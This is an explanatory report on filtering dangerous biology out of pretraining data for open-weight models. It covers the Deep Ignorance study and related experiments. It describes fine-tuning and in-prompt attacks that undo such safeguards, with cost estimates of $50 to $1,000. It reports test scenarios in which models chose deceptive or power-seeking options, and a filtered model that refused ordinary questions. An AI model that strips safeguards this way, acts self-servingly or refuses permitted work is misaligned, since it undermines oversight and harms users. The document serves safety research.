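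In EleutherAI's account, O'Brien and colleagues count the filter as tamper-resistant if the model stays below the unfiltered baseline after the attack. They don't expect the filter to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but hope it will be enough against "data-scarce actors". The University of Oxford's publicity piece, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, quotes Stephen Casper, the paper's other lead author, as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the result, because the filtered models did acquire some of the missing knowledge during those attempts.

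### What reversing the filter costs

Resistance ten times that of a very weak safeguard may still be low. The attack used about 300 million tokens, compared with 550 billion for the original training, so it needed less than a thousandth of the computation. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, estimated that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100.

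Fully recovering the lost performance might cost more than estimated, because the filtered models in the original experiment were still behind the unfiltered one when the run ended. This hardly changes the conclusion, since an attacker could spend ten times the estimate and still pay less than $1,000.

O'Brien and colleagues had largely conceded the point about computing, writing that anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could almost certainly continue for thousands more at little extra cost. They argued that the main obstacle would be data. They suggested that a good fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require substantial expert help; WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Maiwald and colleagues accept part of this argument. Their figure is based on the assumption that a suitable dataset is already available, and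 they note that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a model.

The filter's protection therefore depends mostly on how hard the data is to get, which the experiment did not measure. The $200,000 figure is only a rough guide. It covers the whole benchmark, including its test questions and other subjects such as cybersecurity, so the biology papers alone must have cost less. But WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, which could be much harder to collect. O'Brien and colleagues say nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how well it works.

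The filter looks most useful against people with little money, expertise or access to data. It also protects against accidental removal. It would probably do little to stop a well-organised group with its own biologists, though such a group may also have less need of a chatbot's help with biology.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a more basic challenge. It argues that an unfiltered model can be given the same apparent tamper resistance with few resources, so resistance alone may not be evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

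### Attempts to strengthen the filter

The researchers also tested whether adding false information would help more than only leaving out true information. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two corrupted versions of the biothreat papers. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced the dangerous content with a jumble of high-school cell biology. They mixed these documents into the annealing data of models that already had the strong filter.

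The false documents didn't work. They seemed to slow the models' learning slightly during hostile fine-tuning, but only on the multiple-choice test. On most other measures, they made no difference or raised the models' scores.

This is odd, since false biology shouldn't teach a model true biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents may have made the models familiar enough with biology vocabulary to exploit shortcuts in the test. Another possible reason they give is that Claude corrupted each paper separately, so the errors did not add up to any consistent false belief. If the first explanation is right, it also casts some doubt on the main results, because scores on these tests can rise without any gain in knowledge.

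*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a later experiment on medical knowledge, had more success with a different method. It trained models of up to at least 1 billion parameters on a filtered corpus, and between ordinary training steps it added steps of gradient ascent, which adjust the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To bring the 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone. The method involves a trade-off with performance on ordinary text, but the trade-off became more favourable as the models got larger.

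If the result holds for larger models and for biothreat knowledge, filtering would be a starting point for stronger safeguards. But a 20-fold increase would raise the cost of a $50 attack to only $1,000. The extra tokens might be a bigger obstacle than the money, because an attacker who needs 20 times as much relevant text might not find enough.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use biothreat information supplied in its prompt. To find out how much this matters, the researchers had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biothreat papers. Each model answered the questions twice, once with the abstract in the prompt and once without it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it.

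The small remaining gap may reflect background knowledge, which helps in understanding an abstract. But filtering clearly had not removed the models' ability to understand biology when it was given to them. The test also resembles how people now use language models, which often search the web and work from what they find.

Circuit breaking helps with this problem because it disrupts the model's processing of biothreat text wherever the text comes from, including the prompt. When the researchers applied it to the filtered models, those models resisted answering the questions even when the prompt included the abstract. The combination also worked better than filtering alone against prompts with sample answers and against direct changes to the models' internal activity, and about as well on the other tests.

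Filtering survives a moderate amount of fine-tuning, but it fails when an attacker gives the model a document containing the relevant information. Circuit breaking withstands that attack but is undone by fine-tuning. None of the defences in the study withstood both attacks combined, in which the attacker first fine-tunes the model to remove the circuit breaking and then supplies the document.

A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from a filtered model's ability to learn from a prompt. The company could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users who need it, such as vaccine researchers. This doesn't work with open weights, because the developer can't control what people put in the prompt.

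In 2025 the researchers argued in a footnote that if a search tool can find dangerous information, a model using that tool would add little, because a person could use it directly. That was reasonable for a chatbot that summarised search results, but it is less convincing for an agent that can plan a project, carry out many of the steps and correct its own mistakes, because the agent offers much more than the facts it retrieves.

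### How far the results carry

The researchers tested one size of model, on text alone, in one subject. They had not fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. Their attacks also set only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because someone else may find a better attack than any they tried.

The most important gap concerns larger models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that it is unclear whether larger models, and models that learn more from the same amount of data, need more extensive filtering. No one knows whether a capable model could work out the missing facts from harmless text that passes the filter, either. They contrast Deep Ignorance with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, for which one implementation of filtering proved ineffective. The difference is hard to explain because developers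 rarely disclose how much text they removed or how they chose it. The type of harm also matters, since filtering out toxic text has not given the same protection.

Despite these doubts, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists filtering among the most durable defences, but warns developers not to rely on it alone.

By late 2026 Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, had come to worry that the paper was too optimistic. It had concentrated on what filtering could achieve, and in hindsight O'Brien thought it should have stressed that filtering is not enough to make an open-weight model safe. O'Brien also regretted treating fine-tuning as a minor threat. The reasoning in 2025 was that models offered little to an attacker who already had search tools or the relevant data, but O'Brien now thinks this relied too heavily on the chatbots of that summer. AI agents have since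 become far more useful, even to people who already know how to do the work.

This reassessment changes how much protection a filtered model's ignorance provides when the model can look up information and act on it, but the measurements still stand. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to help for a while but then fail as models improve. He wants open-weight developers to invest in methods that would stop a model from learning the dangerous material later or reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt.

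## Which parts of the open stack did the experiment depend on?

EleutherAI could run the Deep Ignorance experiment because other groups had already published most of what it needed. No single release supplied everything, and O'Brien and colleagues used little of Pythia. They copied the architecture of Pythia 6.9B and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They did not use its weights, which had been trained on unfiltered text, or its corpus, the Pile. The Pile has about 334 billion tokens, so a 550-billion-token run would have required a lot of repetition.

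The experiment depended even less on OLMo. The annealing data loosely followed the OLMo 2 recipe but included more science, and OLMo 2 32B was one of the three models used to identify guessable test questions.

| Part | What the experiment used | Who can get it | Could the researchers have managed without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | A copy of DCLM without duplicates, from the AI company Zyphra | Anyone | No, but another large public corpus would do |
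| Training code | EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX | Anyone | No, but other public code would do |
| Labelled biology papers | Two sets from the makers of WMDP | The biothreat set requires an application | No |
| Test of biothreat knowledge | WMDP-Bio | Anyone | No |
| Annealing data | Unseen DCLM pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia, instruction data | Anyone | Yes, with a less clear result |
| Architecture and tokenizer | Those of Pythia 6.9B | Anyone | Yes, with more design work |
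| Keywords, labels and rewritten papers | Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B | Anyone who accepts Meta's licence | Yes, with far more human labour |
| Classifier | ModernBERT-Large | Anyone | Yes, since the strong filter doesn't use it |
| Code for running tests | Language Model Evaluation Harness | Anyone | Yes, with more programming |
| Checks on the test questions | Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, OLMo 2 32B and OpenAI's o3 | o3 only through OpenAI | Yes, but the scores would mean less |
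| Questions about abstracts, and false papers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Only through Anthropic | Yes, for the main comparison |

### What an outsider could not have done without

The experiment needed an editable corpus and code to train a model on the edited version. Both have substitutes. For example, Glarou and Jaggi ran their filtering experiment on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. But someone must still have published a suitable corpus and training code. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a later study that trained models of the same size, credits EleutherAI, Zyphra, Ai2 and Hugging Face with sparing the researchers the work of collecting a corpus and writing code to train across many chips.

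The labelled biology papers that supplied the filter's keywords were harder to replace. WMDP's developers share the biothreat papers only with people who register and apply. They have not published their own keyword list or said which paper each test question came from. The labelled papers were among the few inputs the experiment could not do without, and among the least open. A team without access would have to pay biologists to build its own set. Filtering out a harmless subject avoids this problem, which is one practical reason to filter out medicine instead.

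The annealing phase was useful but not strictly necessary. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the download page for the baseline model, lists scores from before and after this phase. Before annealing, the unfiltered model scored 38.3% on the robust multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, and the model with the strong filter scored 33.3%, a gap of only about two standard errors. After annealing, the gap grew to 7.6 points, or more than three standard errors. On the cloze version, the filtered model was already near chance before annealing, about ten points below the baseline. Without annealing, the experiment would still have found the effect, but the multiple-choice result would have been weak evidence for it.

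### What saved money and labour

Llama 3.3 mainly served as a substitute for human labelers. A biologist spending five minutes on each of the 75,000 web pages it labeled would have needed 6,250 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Llama's labels are presumably less reliable than an expert's, but the researchers could not have afforded that many expert labels.

The researchers built their classifier on ModernBERT, so they didn't have to train one from scratch. They first tried two older models, BERT and SciBERT, which did worse, probably because ModernBERT can process much longer passages at once. An older model might still have made a usable filter.

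The experiment used closed models only for secondary tasks. Besides Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied sample rewrites for Llama 3.1 to imitate, and o3 identified the 197 questions that don't work in cloze form. None of them helped build the strong filter or train the unfiltered baseline, so a team without closed models could still have made the central comparison, though it would have learned less about attacks that put information in the prompt.

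### The saving from shared checkpoints

The researchers trained six combinations of filters, counting the unfiltered baseline and the extra weak filter. Training each one separately would have taken

6 × (500 + 50) = 3,300 billion tokens.

But there were only four versions of the pretraining corpus: unfiltered, extra weak, weak and strong. The researchers could train one model on each, save a checkpoint, and start more than one annealing run from the same checkpoint. The weak and strong versions each led to two finished models. The total was then

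(4 × 500) + (6 × 50) = 2,300 billion tokens,

a saving of 30%. A full run took 15,632 H100-hours (one hour on one H100 chip), so sharing checkpoints saved about 28,400 hours, or $57,000 at $2 an hour.

Sharing also makes some comparisons cleaner. Two models from the same checkpoint have identical pretraining, so any difference between them comes from annealing. But they also share any chance effects of the pretraining run. Biothreat knowledge fell in all four of the main filter combinations, but those four models came from just two filtered pretraining runs, and the researchers compared them all with a single baseline. The evidence is still good, but weaker than four independent repeats would have been.

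None of this required a published checkpoint, because the researchers had made the checkpoints themselves. Publishing them extends the saving to outsiders, who can test a new annealing mix by starting from one of the four and training on 50 billion tokens. This takes about 1,420 H100-hours, which at $2 an hour costs under $3,000, compared with $31,000 for a full run.

### What the released models let others study

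EleutherAI released 18 models. Each of the four pretraining runs has 101 checkpoints, and each annealing run has 11. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced, that is roughly one for every 5 billion tokens. Models with circuit breaking have no intermediate checkpoints, because the researchers applied that method to finished models.

With a series of checkpoints, researchers can see when the filtered and unfiltered models begin to differ, and whether biothreat knowledge builds up steadily or appears late in training. They can also compare the internals of two models that differ only in their data. O'Brien and colleagues hoped this would show how a model that never learned something differs internally from one trained to suppress it.

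The scores on the download page show that annealing changed the models' general performance more than any filter did. The unfiltered model's average on general tests fell from 60.2% to 56.1% during annealing, almost entirely because its score on LAMBADA, the last-word test, dropped by 16 points. This drop is another reason to give little weight to the differences between filters on that test.

The extra weak filter deleted about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the strong filter. It removed 28% of above-chance accuracy on the multiple-choice test and 61% on the cloze test, while the strong filter removed 42% on multiple choice and all of it on cloze. A much narrower filter therefore seems to achieve a good part of the effect, although each figure comes from a single training run.

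Continuing a training run exactly requires the optimizer state as well as the weights. The optimizer state holds running averages of the training program's recent adjustments, and a run restarted without it may behave differently for a while. EleutherAI said on the download page that it was still uploading the optimizer states and the checkpoints in their original format. It has since set up a separate page for the baseline, *neox ckpt deep ignorance unfiltered*. A missing optimizer state matters less for a new annealing run, which resets the learning rate anyway.

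EleutherAI also published the filtering code, the unfiltered data mixes and the training settings.

### Who has used them

Tice and colleagues at the British group Geodesic Research, including Kyle O'Brien, reused the most computation. They wanted to know whether training on so much text about badly behaved AI makes models behave worse. For their baseline, they took the unfiltered Deep Ignorance checkpoint from before the annealing phase and gave it a new final phase of 50 billion tokens, which saved them a 500-billion-token run. They then trained other models from scratch, either filtering out text about AI or adding invented stories about AI systems.

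The baseline model chose the harmful or self-serving option in 45% of test scenarios. Filtering out discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, and adding stories about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%. The researchers also started from the shared checkpoint and added the stories only in the final phase, which gave most of the benefit with a fraction of the training. This shortcut can't remove knowledge the model has already learned.

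In *Bergson*, a paper on a software library for data attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used the strongly filtered model to look for the words that teach biothreat proxy knowledge. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biothreat papers and ordinary annealing data, then scored how much each token contributed to its test performance. To check the scores, they retrained the model without the top-scoring tenth of the tokens. Its error on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random tenth.

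A filtered model suits this kind of work because it starts with little biothreat knowledge, so most of what it gains must come from the new text. The result could lead to filters that remove only a sentence or two from a document. But it comes from fine-tuning, and the same tokens may matter less in pretraining. Quirke and colleagues did not release the resulting model.

Their library also shows why intermediate checkpoints are valuable. They compared four attribution methods on a small fine-tuned model, which they retrained 400 times to measure the true effects. The method that works back through every training step had a correlation of 0.98 with those effects. One that uses a handful of checkpoints reached 0.39, and two that use only the final model reached 0.26 and 0.18. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen come without intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can apply the two better methods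 to their own fine-tuning runs but not to the original pretraining.

Other researchers have tested the safeguard itself. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) included Deep Ignorance in a comparison of methods meant to resist further training, and left out methods whose developers had not published models. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* used the released filtered and unfiltered models to challenge the original claim about tamper resistance. EleutherAI had asked for this kind of scrutiny, which would have been impossible if the weights had stayed private.

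Most of these studies needed only finished models. The exception is *Alignment Pretraining*, which needed a checkpoint from partway through training and an editable corpus.

### Computing power

A public corpus and working code are little use to a team that can't pay for training. At $2 per H100-hour, one matched pair at the scale of Deep Ignorance would cost about $63,000, and three pairs with different seeds about $188,000.

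At the same price, the 2,300 billion tokens for the six variants would cost $131,000, but the contract for all the project's pretraining was $476,000. Higher chip prices, trial runs, extra models and time lost to faulty hardware could all have contributed to the difference. Budgets based only on the final training runs are likely to be far too low.

Filtering added less than 1% to the FLOP count but took a larger share of chip time. O'Brien and colleagues report that the full filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half. If the chips were reserved throughout, that is around 2,900 H100-hours, or 18% of the chip time needed to train one model. A team needs to run each filter only once, however many models it then trains.

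In their account of the project, O'Brien and colleagues blamed cost for the lack of earlier public research on filtering. Universities and nonprofits could rarely afford pretraining. Companies could, but they had commercial reasons to keep their methods secret and worried about copyright lawsuits over their data. The researchers hoped that cheaper chips and better tools would bring more outsiders into the field.

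Some questions can be studied with much less hardware. Glarou and Jaggi, at the Swiss university EPFL, trained their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, on a single chip and their largest, with 1.03 billion, on five older A100s. By a rough measure, parameters times training tokens, their largest run used about 1/180 as much computation as a Deep Ignorance run. Since models this small can score near chance on multiple-choice questions, Glarou and Jaggi instead measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answers. Small experiments are good for comparing methods but can't show what a filter would do to a model capable enough to be dangerous.

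Finding that out requires matched pairs of models at increasing sizes, and money has been the obstacle. In early 2026 O'Brien wrote that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to do such a study but didn't have enough computing power. He hoped they could start that year, perhaps in the second half. Maiwald and colleagues, reviewing the evidence in October, cited Rathi and Radford's study of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters as the most relevant on scale. Its results suggest that filtering has a larger effect on larger models, but its models were much smaller than even those in Deep Ignorance. A single matched pair the size of Olmo 3 32B would cost over $5 million, more than ten times the Deep Ignorance contract.

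AI agents may reduce the labour involved, but they add a dependence on closed models. O'Brien reported in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable managed training runs for him without trouble, but that its safeguards flagged some requests to make the training code run faster. He didn't yet know how much this would slow his safety research.

### Who pays

The cloud company CoreWeave donated the chips that EleutherAI used to develop the filters for Deep Ignorance. The fine-tuning attacks ran on Isambard, a British academic computing cluster. A fellowship from the Cambridge ERA:AI programme partly funded O'Brien, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, contributed researchers.

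Tice and colleagues also relied on Isambard, for training runs that each took about 20,000 H100-hours. They thank the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which gave them access, along with Lindley Lentati and Cambridge Inference. Even with this help, they did not have the resources to repeat any run with a different seed.

These arrangements supported particular projects, so a group that depends on them can't easily plan a series of larger models over several years. Ai2's $152 million project for scientific models could give filtering researchers better corpora and code, but they would still have to find chips to train their models on.

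## What have other experiments on open corpora found?

Most other researchers have trained smaller models and removed safer subjects, such as medicine. This has let them vary things that O'Brien and colleagues had to leave fixed, including the size of the model and the size of the pieces of text the filter removes. In these studies, filtering out a subject had a larger effect on larger models. Filtering out toxic or other harmful text has worked much less reliably, and has sometimes made later safety training less effective.

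### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter must keep or delete a whole document, even if only one paragraph is about the unwanted subject, while a token filter can remove just that paragraph. Rathi and Radford compared the two by training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. They aimed to remove medical knowledge and keep knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology. They had first tried the broader FineWeb corpus, but even 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on it did badly on medical tests.

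Labelling individual tokens is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match recognisable topics. They chose a public one for Google's Gemma 2 9B, identified 600 medical features with Claude's help, and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical activity, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" counts as medical, not just "catheter". Running Gemma over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and used it to train a much smaller classifier.

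They then trained 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, the token filter reduced biology ability less than the document filter did.

To see how the effect changes with size, they calculated a compute slowdown:

slowdown = *C* / *C*₀(ℓ).

The slowdown is *C*/*C*₀(ℓ), where *C* is the computation used to train the filtered model, ℓ is its average prediction error on medical text, and *C*₀(ℓ) is the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for the token filter that replaces medical tokens with a blank marker. After full training, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The slowdown grew with model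 size for both kinds of filter.

The 7,000 figure is probably rough. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to model size, so computation grew with the square of the size, and the largest run would have used about 870 times as much as the smallest. They therefore seem to have extrapolated the curve below their smallest unfiltered model to get a 7,000-fold slowdown. Prediction error also makes token filtering look more effective than it is, because a model that was never trained to produce medical words gives them very low probabilities, however much it has learned about them.

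For this reason they also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. On open-ended health questions, Claude rated the token-filtered model's answers 10 to 20 times lower for correctness. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Document filtering did less damage to the open-ended answers.

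When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made token filtering much less effective. A poor classifier could still work if they set its threshold low enough to catch nearly all the medical text, though it then also caught a lot of harmless text. This lowered general performance, but larger models recovered much of the lost ability from the remaining text.

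### Confining a subject to removable parts

Knowledge localisation is another way to deal with labelling errors. Developers train the model on the whole corpus, including the unwanted subject, but try to confine knowledge of that subject to a small set of weights that they can delete later.

The usual method is gradient routing. In ordinary training, any passage can change any weight. With gradient routing, the passage's label determines which weights it can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a few weights in each layer for the forget domain and used three rules:

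- Text labelled as belonging to the forget domain passes through the whole model but changes only the reserved weights.
- Text confidently labelled as harmless passes through with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All other text trains the whole model in the normal way.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

Their main test trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They compared localisation with a weak filter that deleted only biology articles and a strict one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Localisation removed more biology knowledge than either filter, and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. It needed about 5% or 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

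The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology until they matched an unfiltered one. That took 92 million tokens of biology text after localisation or strict filtering, 85 million after weak filtering, and 13 million after an unlearning method called RMU. The 92 million tokens are roughly two-thirds of the biology text in the original corpus, so localisation seems to have left the model with little knowledge of biology.

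Here the weak filter lasted 6.5 times as long as unlearning, compared with the tenfold advantage reported for Deep Ignorance. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, document filtering lasted only 1.5 times as long as RMU, and the blank-marker token filter lasted 13 times as long. The ratio clearly depends on the filter, the unlearning method and the size of the model.

Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of mislabelling by trying to remove Spanish from models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the labelled text starts to fill the reserved weights, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those weights too. The leakage shrank as the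 models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But these are tiny models, and Spanish is much easier to separate from English than dangerous virology is from ordinary virology.

### GRAM and the cost of several versions

In July 2026 Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the model. The output of that part of the layer is

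*h*_out = Σ *mᵢ* *Eᵢ*(*h*_in),

where *E*₁ is a large shared core, each other *Eᵢ* is the module for one subject, and *mᵢ* is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. When the model trains on virology, the program always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. On general text it updates the shared weights, occasionally with a random module switched on, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules.

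In the most realistic test, the researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on a general corpus of 16 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, arXiv papers and public code. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Half of the batches on these subjects updated the shared weights. Switching off a subject's module still removed knowledge of that subject about as well as leaving its text out of training, and general performance was nearly as good as the unfiltered model's.

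A developer might want a public version of this model with none of the four subjects, and four versions for different groups of specialists that each include one subject. Filtering would take five training runs, while GRAM takes only one because the developer chooses the modules after training. The modules also work in combination, so four of them give 2⁴ = 16 versions. A company could delete the modules before releasing the weights openly.

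A simpler method did almost as well as GRAM: training a model on the filtered corpus, then fine-tuning a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each subject. GRAM was better when several subjects were switched on together and when labels were missing. The researchers measured the second advantage with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that the baseline needed to reach the same prediction error as the model being tested. A lower ratio on a removed subject means the model knows less about it. With half the corpus unlabelled, the ratio was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters.

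A ratio of 0.60 amounts to a slowdown of less than twofold, but it can't be compared directly with the figure of 7,000. Roland and colleagues measured progress within a single run at one model size, while Rathi and Radford compared runs at different sizes.

Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering at every size, and both methods removed subjects more effectively in larger models. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general language from any text, so losing one subject affects them little, while larger models learn more that is specific to the subject.

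This is encouraging, but the researchers kept virology and removed the other three subjects, so the runs don't show how removing virology scales. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters didn't fit the trend, which they attribute to GRAM's settings. Their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in Deep Ignorance. They also used the same amount at every size, so it became a smaller share of the training data as the models grew, which alone would make larger models look more resistant.

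Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the GRAM results preliminary, and says the company has not used the method in any production model and may never do so. Roland and colleagues don't yet know whether training a model to be a chatbot would weaken the separation between modules. Like filtering, localisation is probably vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt, as Shilov and colleagues expect of their own version.

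### When removing bad text backfires

The results are different when the unwanted text is toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models from scratch on C4, a public web corpus that its makers had already cleaned, rather than on Ai2's corpus. They added posts from the forum 4chan in proportions ranging from 0% to 25% of the text. Each run took less than 12 hours on 16 H100s, or under $400 at $2 per chip-hour, so they could afford two seeds for every mixture.

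The models trained on more 4chan text generally produced more toxic text, as expected, but were easier to detoxify. The best mixture had 10% 4chan text. In the table, toxicity runs from 0 to 100 on prompts from the ToxiGen test, and error is the average prediction error on ordinary web text. Steering means finding the pattern of internal activity that goes with toxic text and pushing the model away from it as it generates text. Preference training is fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers.

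| Treatment | Toxicity, clean corpus | Error, clean corpus | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

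Strong steering damages the 4chan model's general ability more than the clean model's, so comparing the two at that strength is a little unfair. But the 4chan model with medium steering has much lower toxicity than the clean model with strong steering (8.2 versus 19.8), and slightly less error.

Li and colleagues explain this result by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some concepts have to share dimensions. If *v*ᵢ is the direction that represents toxicity, the entanglement of toxicity is the largest overlap |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| with the direction of any other concept. A concept that rarely appears in training tends to overlap more with others, and pushing the model away from it disturbs them too. In a toy model, entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of a rare feature.

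The evidence that toxic text protects against deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, computer-generated attack prompts succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. With only 200 prompts, this gap could be noise.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with a wider range of harmful text. They scored documents in the public corpora behind SmolLM2 from 0 (safe) to 5, then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on them. After the same kind of safety fine-tuning, all the models almost always refused harmful requests. But after further fine-tuning on harmless school maths problems, the model trained on the full corpus complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one trained only on documents scoring 0 complied with 43.8%.

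Adding text worked better than removing it. Rewriting mildly unsafe documents so that they explained the risks reduced compliance to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and adding essays on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. The researchers then marked unsafe passages with a special tag during pretraining and steered the model away from text likely to lead to the tag, which cut compliance to about 8%.

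### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues suggested a way to reconcile these results with their own. A tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. The model may also need some examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid. A scientific fact is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a model that never reads them is unlikely to produce it.

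The studies also measured different things. Maini and colleagues counted how often a model agreed to help, not whether the help was any good. A model that knows no virology might agree to explain how to modify a virus and then get everything wrong. It would be rated unsafe on their measure but safe on a test of dangerous knowledge.

The distinction is plausible, but O'Brien and colleagues offered it as speculation, and it is still mostly an explanation after the fact. They tested Maini and colleagues' models further and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning attacks. This confirms that the results differ but doesn't explain why, since the experiments used different subjects, model sizes, filters and tests. A direct test would be to filter facts out of one copy of a corpus and a tendency out of another, then measure both kinds of effect in every model.

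Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment gives the idea some support. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with blank markers refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The researchers think this model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model can't recognise toxicity that way, because toxic sentences use mostly ordinary words.

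But the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So removing knowledge can also make a model harder to control, at least with the cruder, document-level filter. This could matter for Deep Ignorance, which filtered whole documents and never trained its models to refuse.

The clearest evidence against a sharp distinction between knowledge and tendencies comes from Tice and colleagues, who removed text about AI from the Deep Ignorance corpus. Their keyword filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including science fiction about machines like HAL 9000. Filtering reduced harmful or self-serving choices on their main questions, and cut them from 40% to 22% on a second set. Removing text therefore reduced willingness to deceive or seek power, which is surely a tendency.

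Their other results look more like Li and colleagues'. Adding invented stories about badly behaved AI raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51% on the main questions and had no effect on the second set of questions. The researchers then turned all the models into assistants using Ai2's public fine-tuning data for Olmo 3. Afterwards, the model trained on stories about badly behaved AI behaved better than the unfiltered baseline, but the model trained on stories about well-behaved AI still did best. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, that model made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. Adding the stories about well-behaved AI lowered average scores on ability tests by two to four points.

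In both studies, leaving out bad examples improved the model before fine-tuning, but keeping them sometimes made later training more effective. These results don't establish that filtering fails to work on tendencies, but for developers who plan to do safety training anyway, adding good examples seems more useful than deleting bad ones.

Another option is to keep the bad examples but limit when they affect the model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes training Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super further on 600 million tokens. Half of the tokens showed unsafe behaviour tied to a special "quarantine" marker, so that the model would learn to behave that way only when the marker was present. The other half repeated ordinary pretraining data. Starting from existing weights makes this approach practical for a very large model.

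### Larger models and the text a filter misses

Rathi and Radford's models and the GRAM runs both suggest that filtering removes more of the targeted ability as models grow. This trend could still reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few documents that a filter misses.

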